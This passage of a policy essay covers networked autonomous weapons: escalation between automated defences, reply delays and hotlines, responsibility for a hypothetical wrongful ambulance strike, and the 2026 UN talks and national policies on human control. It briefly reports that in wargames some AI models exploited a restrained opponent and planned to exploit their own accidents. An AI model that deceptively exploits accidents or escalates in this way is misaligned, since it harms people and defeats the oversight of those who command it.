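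The Cuban missile crisis supports the political reply but also shows that it depends on leaders having time to reconsider. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, but he chose to wait, and the crisis was settled the next day. An automatic rule would have triggered the strike before he could make that choice.

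Political restraint may also weaken as machines replace soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that governments will find it easier to start small conflicts when fewer of their own people would die, and that some of those conflicts could escalate. The appeal to political restraint is therefore most convincing for full-scale war, which leaders have strong reasons to avoid, and less so for a border clash that could kill hundreds of people before any leader hears of it.

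### Delays, limits on counter-fire and incident channels

An army can delay its replies without its rival's agreement. If each round takes 30 seconds, intensity doubles in a little over two minutes. If one army waits five minutes before each reply, a round takes five and a half minutes and doubling takes about 24 minutes. The delay doesn't change the growth per round, but it gives officers time to reduce it.

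A five-minute delay before firing is too long to stop a missile that arrives in one minute. The delay therefore has to apply to counter-fire, meaning attacks on whatever launched the missile, while defences against the missile stay automatic. The drawback is that the enemy's launcher can fire again or drive away during the delay.

The neighbour could also limit how strongly its network replies without human approval. Against an opponent that replies at 1.3, any limit below 1/1.3 (about 0.77) makes the exchange die out. But the neighbour doesn't know the opponent's number, and an opponent who discovered the limit could exploit it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained and lost all four games against other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. A limit that applies only to automatic replies is harder to exploit, because officers can still order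 stronger replies.

Two states could promise each other such limits, but compliance would be difficult to check. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under a 1987 nuclear treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument exists for a trained model, and an army could change a firing limit minutes after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish formal arms control from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring agreed limits.

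Incident channels are one such measure. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea between their navies. A similar channel between the two armies at the border would let the town's officers report that they had shot down the survey drone by mistake. In Payne's games, neither side could tell an opponent's accident from an attack, and some models produced plans to exploit their own accidents. An enemy may suspect that a telephone call reporting a mistake is also a ploy, so the officers would be more convincing if they also switched off the launcher where the neighbour could see it.

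The call also has to come in time. If an officer needs five minutes to reach his counterpart and each round of fighting takes 30 seconds, the fighting will have grown almost fivefold by the time they speak. If one side waits five minutes before each reply, the call goes through before the first round ends.

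## Responsibility and rules for the whole network

After a mistaken launch, an army can identify which launcher fired, but deciding who is responsible is harder when several people and programs, possibly from two countries, contributed to the mistake.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to work out who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computer systems in 1996, because teams build them from parts that other teams wrote.

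Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because people can't fairly answer for a machine whose behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmer nor the commander could justly take the blame, and that blaming the machine made no sense.

A complete record of what everyone did and knew would let investigators distinguish the problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap. If the problem was many hands, they could divide the blame among the people involved, though they might argue about the shares. In a true responsibility gap, they would find that nobody had done anything wrong.

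### One wrongful strike

An air ambulance takes off at night near the town that the example network defends. The long-range radar, which belongs to an allied army, misreports it as hostile. The report reaches the fusion model twice, once directly and once through a neighbouring battery. The ally has removed the radar's identity from both messages to protect its secrets, so the model counts them as independent evidence. As a result, it rates the aircraft 98 percent likely to be hostile instead of 68 percent. An approver accepts the target, and a launcher destroys the ambulance.

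| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor owner (the ally) | Its reports travelled by two routes without the radar's identity | Put the same random number on both copies, which would have revealed nothing about the radar |
| Model developer | The model treats reports without an identity as independent | Made the model flag such reports |
| Approver | The screen showed "hostile, 98 percent" | Telephoned the airfield, at the cost of falling behind |
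| Commander | Approvers had stopped telephoning to keep up with the queue | Added staff or slowed the attacks |
| State | Its purchasing office knew that nobody had tested the network with allied data | Required that test before use |

Anyone who had combined what the ally knew with what the developer knew could have predicted the double counting. This is therefore a case of many hands, in which several people share responsibility unequally. The commander bears the most, because he knew that his staff were skipping the call that would have saved the crew, and he had the power to restore it. The approver bears much less, but an army that answers every question with "a human approved it" puts all the responsibility on her.

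Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful, as Sagan warned that redundancy can. Suppose four people each have a 60 percent chance of catching an error, independently of one another. Only 2.6 percent of errors get past all four (0.4⁴). If each person relaxes because three others are checking, and each one's chance of catching an error drops to 20 percent, 41 percent get through (0.8⁴). One careful person working alone would miss about the same share, 40 percent.

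A responsibility gap would require different facts. Suppose the network has no approvers and the radar works properly, but the fusion model misclassifies the ambulance because of a heat pattern that no reasonable test would have included. Critics of Sparrow answer that somebody still chose to use a weapon that was bound to make some unforeseeable errors, and is responsible for taking that risk. This answer is convincing if the risk was unreasonable. If it was reasonable, the crew died in an accident for which nobody is to blame. That is a bad outcome, but conventional weapons can cause it too, for example when a shell with a hidden defect falls short.

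### The reply from existing law

Governments that oppose new rules argue that the law already assigns responsibility. They have a good case on state responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces. The ambulance crew's families would not have to choose between the approver and the commander, because both acted for the same state. They would have to show that the strike broke the law, and a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. The main question would be whether the people behind the attack had met their duty to verify the target.

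The ally is harder to hold responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances, and the ally knew about the missing identity but not about the ambulance.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible if he knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An approver who honestly believes the aircraft is hostile normally commits no war crime, so the doctrine would not normally apply to his commander. A military court could still punish the commander for neglecting his own duties if its national law allows.

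The reply is that violations are hard to prove. Most of these rules depend on what people knew, and the evidence is in logs, model versions and messages that the armed forces hold and usually classify. Each person can point to another's part in the error. Families also have few courts to turn to, because the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 the immunity of states from foreign lawsuits over their forces' wartime acts. Outsiders can still sometimes reach a finding about a state. After the Minab school strike, a UN mission concluded that the United States had taken too few precautions, though it had much less evidence about individuals.

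In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is at fault. Victims' families would then not have to work out which part of the network caused the harm. But the scheme would put less pressure on careless commanders, and states have shown little interest in accepting such liability.

### Records of AI use in strikes

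On 2 February 2024 the US military struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for those strikes. The United States has since reportedly said it could not determine whether AI was used in 2024 strikes in Iraq.

That second statement should count as unconfirmed until its exact wording is public. "Could not determine" might mean that no record exists, nobody searched, or officials found the term "AI" too vague for a yes-or-no answer. The statement is compatible with Moore's account, because a headquarters can know that it used image recognition during a campaign without knowing whether the software contributed to a particular target. If the report is right, investigators of a wrongful strike could not begin to divide responsibility between the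 model's developer and the people who used it.

A useful record of the ambulance strike would include the version of each model, every sensor report with its origin and time, the score and threshold, what the approver saw and for how long, and every order sent to the launcher. If each track took up one megabyte, 200 tracks a night would come to 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. The raw radar data and video would need far more storage.

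The machines' clocks also have to agree. In the earlier case of the lost abort, the approvers withdrew their approval at second 8 and the launcher fired at second 12. If the two clocks could differ by five seconds, investigators could not tell whether the launcher fired before or after the withdrawal. A detailed log would also reveal the thresholds to an enemy who stole it, which gives an army some reason to encrypt the log and restrict who can read it, but less reason not to keep one.

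International rules moved away from such records in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged negotiators to keep provisions on making autonomous weapons traceable and explainable. The group later said that the adopted report contains neither term.

### The UN control measures, one at a time

The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS adopted that report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Paragraph 36 contains the report's control measures. The quotations below come from the group's December 2025 draft. Negotiators reworded parts of it before adoption, so the quotations may not match the final text exactly.

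One known change is to the general standard. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, records that the Chair spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the adopted report. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. With the new order, a lawyer could argue that software may exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgment, though the rest of the report makes that reading strained.

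The measures also apply only to systems that fit the UN characterisation. They would cover the example network if it had no approvers, but probably not the ambulance strike, because an approver accepted it.

#### Targets, duration, area and number of engagements

The draft called on states to limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A crew can set all four limits for a lone loitering munition before launch. In a network, each limit means something different depending on whether it applies to one machine or to all of them.

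If each of the four launchers is capped at three engagements, the network can carry out twelve. Capping the whole network at three requires a shared count, and if jamming splits the network, each half may carry out three. The designers could instead issue three electronic permits and make a launcher use one for each engagement. The network would then stay within the cap during a split, but a half without permits could not fire at a real attacker.

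Limits on duration have the same weakness. If every drone must stop after 30 minutes and the network launches a new one each half-hour, the attack can last all day without any drone breaking its limit. Four launchers, each limited to its own area, can likewise cover four times the area allowed to one. A launcher can't enforce a limit on target types at all, because it receives a position and an order and can't check what is there. That limit has to apply where the network identifies the target.

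In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for a tighter restriction, under which states would use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and ban those that target people. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then and a protected object by the afternoon, whereas a tank's status doesn't change in this way. In a network, the restriction would also reduce the harm from old data.

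#### No significant change of mission parameters

The December draft bars a system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters, including by learning in use, without human intervention. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the Chair had adopted "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous.

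Either word works better for one machine than for several. The area a drone searches is its flight time multiplied by its speed and the width of the strip its camera covers. If a route planner, a flight controller and a camera program each raise one of these by 10 percent, no owner would call their own program's change material, but the drone searches a third more ground (1.1³ = 1.33). The network's behaviour can also change while every parameter stays the same. When two of three sensors drop out, the target types and area stay the same, but the identifications get worse.

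To apply this measure to the network, the commander has to set limits on results, such as the total area searched and the minimum number of working sensors, and one program has to check those limits across all nodes. Türkiye stated in the United Nations transcript of 4 September that it reads the final paragraph as permitting autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the choice of parameters more important.

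#### Timely deactivation

The draft called for systems that people can deactivate "in a timely manner and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could rely on a self-destruct timer alone and have no way to call off an attack sooner.

Switching off the fusion model stops new targets from reaching the launchers, but it does not cancel the orders they already hold, and in a kill web another unit's model may take over. A general stop order has to reach every launcher. If each link works 95 percent of the time and fails independently, the order reaches all four launchers 81 percent of the time, but all 30 launchers in a larger network only 21 percent of the time. Orders that expire unless renewed solve much of this problem, because a launcher that loses its link stops when its order expires. Neither method can recall a launched missile that has no link of its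 own. A requirement for the network would therefore have to state how soon the last launcher must stop, and testers would have to measure that time with some links cut.

#### A responsible chain of command

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, insisted in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command must always be human, and that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. A network can meet the requirement for human chains of command and still lack meaningful human control. The ally's radar crew, the staff who run the fusion model and the launcher crews may each have a responsible chain of command, but these chains may meet only near the top, as the Army's and Air Force's did before the Black Hawk shootdown in 1994.

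A rule for the network would require each operation to have one officer who knows which nodes are in the network and can disconnect any of them, whoever owns them. She could refuse unlabelled reports from an ally, though she could not order the ally to label them. In a kill web whose membership changes from one attack to the next, she couldn't approve every combination of nodes, so she would have to control the rules for joining.

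### Directive 3000.09

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes the directive's 2023 update as the policy in force in May 2026. Its central rule is that people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Mako and Al-Thani take this to mean that people must be able to override the system when necessary. The directive's own definition is looser, because it treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

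The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so unlike the UN measures, it applies to the example network even with its approvers in place, provided the network counts as a weapon system. The standard of "appropriate" judgement is easy to apply to one operator and one munition, but for the network, somebody would have to decide what is appropriate at each step, including setting the threshold that determines what the approvers see.

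The 2023 text also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or to stop or request further input. Because the text refers to a weapon system, it raises the same questions as the UN limits. A launcher may stay within its own area while the network exceeds what anyone intended. The requirement to request input is useful, but in the example network the launcher would need a way to identify the right person to contact, and the weapon-assignment model has no link back to the approvers.

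A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or very heavy attacks. A network with human approvers could therefore enter service without this review and later lose the approvers through a change of settings. For the rule to work, removing a human step has to trigger the review even if no hardware changes. The directive also calls for new tests after changes, and these would need to cover the nodes that use a changed model's output as well as the model itself.

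The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, include traceability. Under them, traceability mainly means understanding and documenting how a system was built and how it works. Logging the use of AI in each strike would go further.

### British policy

Britain addresses AI weapons within a broader AI policy, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" and calls for clearly established human responsibility throughout a system's life. It also acknowledges that software can complicate human control by sorting and filtering what decision-makers see, as the recommender in the example network does.

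This wider scope suits a network because the policy applies to the recommender even if a lawyer would not call it part of a weapon. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, adds named senior officers who are responsible for AI within each major part of the ministry. That helps when many people in one organisation share responsibility. A network that crosses from the army to the air force could still have two such officers, each responsible for half, and somebody would also have to be responsible for the connections between the halves. Neither the policy nor the directive sets a number for how much human involvement is enough.

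### Where the states stand

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument by September 2026. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a majority of its members. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that without a shared rule, countries would interpret the law in many different ways, and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The Red Cross considered the July draft a sufficient basis for a treaty but wanted prohibitions that go beyond existing law.

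The United States holds that existing law already requires human judgement in telling combatants from civilians, weighing harm to civilians, and taking precautions. Its delegates add that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore those standards, and that people remain accountable in any case. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Mako and Al-Thani accept that the approach is flexible, and that a defence against incoming drones may need less human input than a munition over a city. They warn that the approach could become a formality without minimum review procedures.

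The "good faith" standard has a particular drawback in a network. In the ambulance strike, the approver, the developer and the ally all met that standard, and the crew still died. "Care" is more demanding, because a careful commander would have kept up the calls to the airfield.

In response to the American point about existing law, Britain conceded that humanitarian law doesn't expressly require human control but argued that armies can't comply with the law without it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Britain's position seems right, but it leaves open how much control is needed.

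Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce the harm war does. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

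The December draft did not ask for constant control. Its measures rely mostly on limits that people set beforehand and on the ability to stop the system, and both allow a fast automatic defence. The objection to constant control is sound, since nobody steers most missiles for their whole flight, but the more serious disagreement is over who may decide that the limits are tight enough.

### The mandate of November 2026

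The September report left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

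States decide by consensus under the convention, so the objectors could hold out for weaker wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night of the talks from a treaty advocate's point of view. By around 2 a.m. on 21 November, "protocol" had become "instrument" in the draft, but states would still "negotiate" one with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By 3:30 all three were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

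The experts have two years, until 2028, to produce it. They will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Both descriptions are accurate, but the consensus rule that produced this mandate will also apply to whatever the experts write.

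Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, negotiating a separate treaty in 1997 after failing to get a ban within the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

A treaty of that kind would also be difficult to apply to networks that allies share. If the ally that owns the long-range radar had joined and the town's government had not, the ally would be supplying tracks to a weapon that it had promised not to use. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions faced a similar problem. It lets members take part in operations with non-members that might use the banned weapons, but they may not use those weapons themselves. It is much harder to tell which country is using a weapon when one country's radar and another's launcher are both parts of it than when one country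 drops a bomb.
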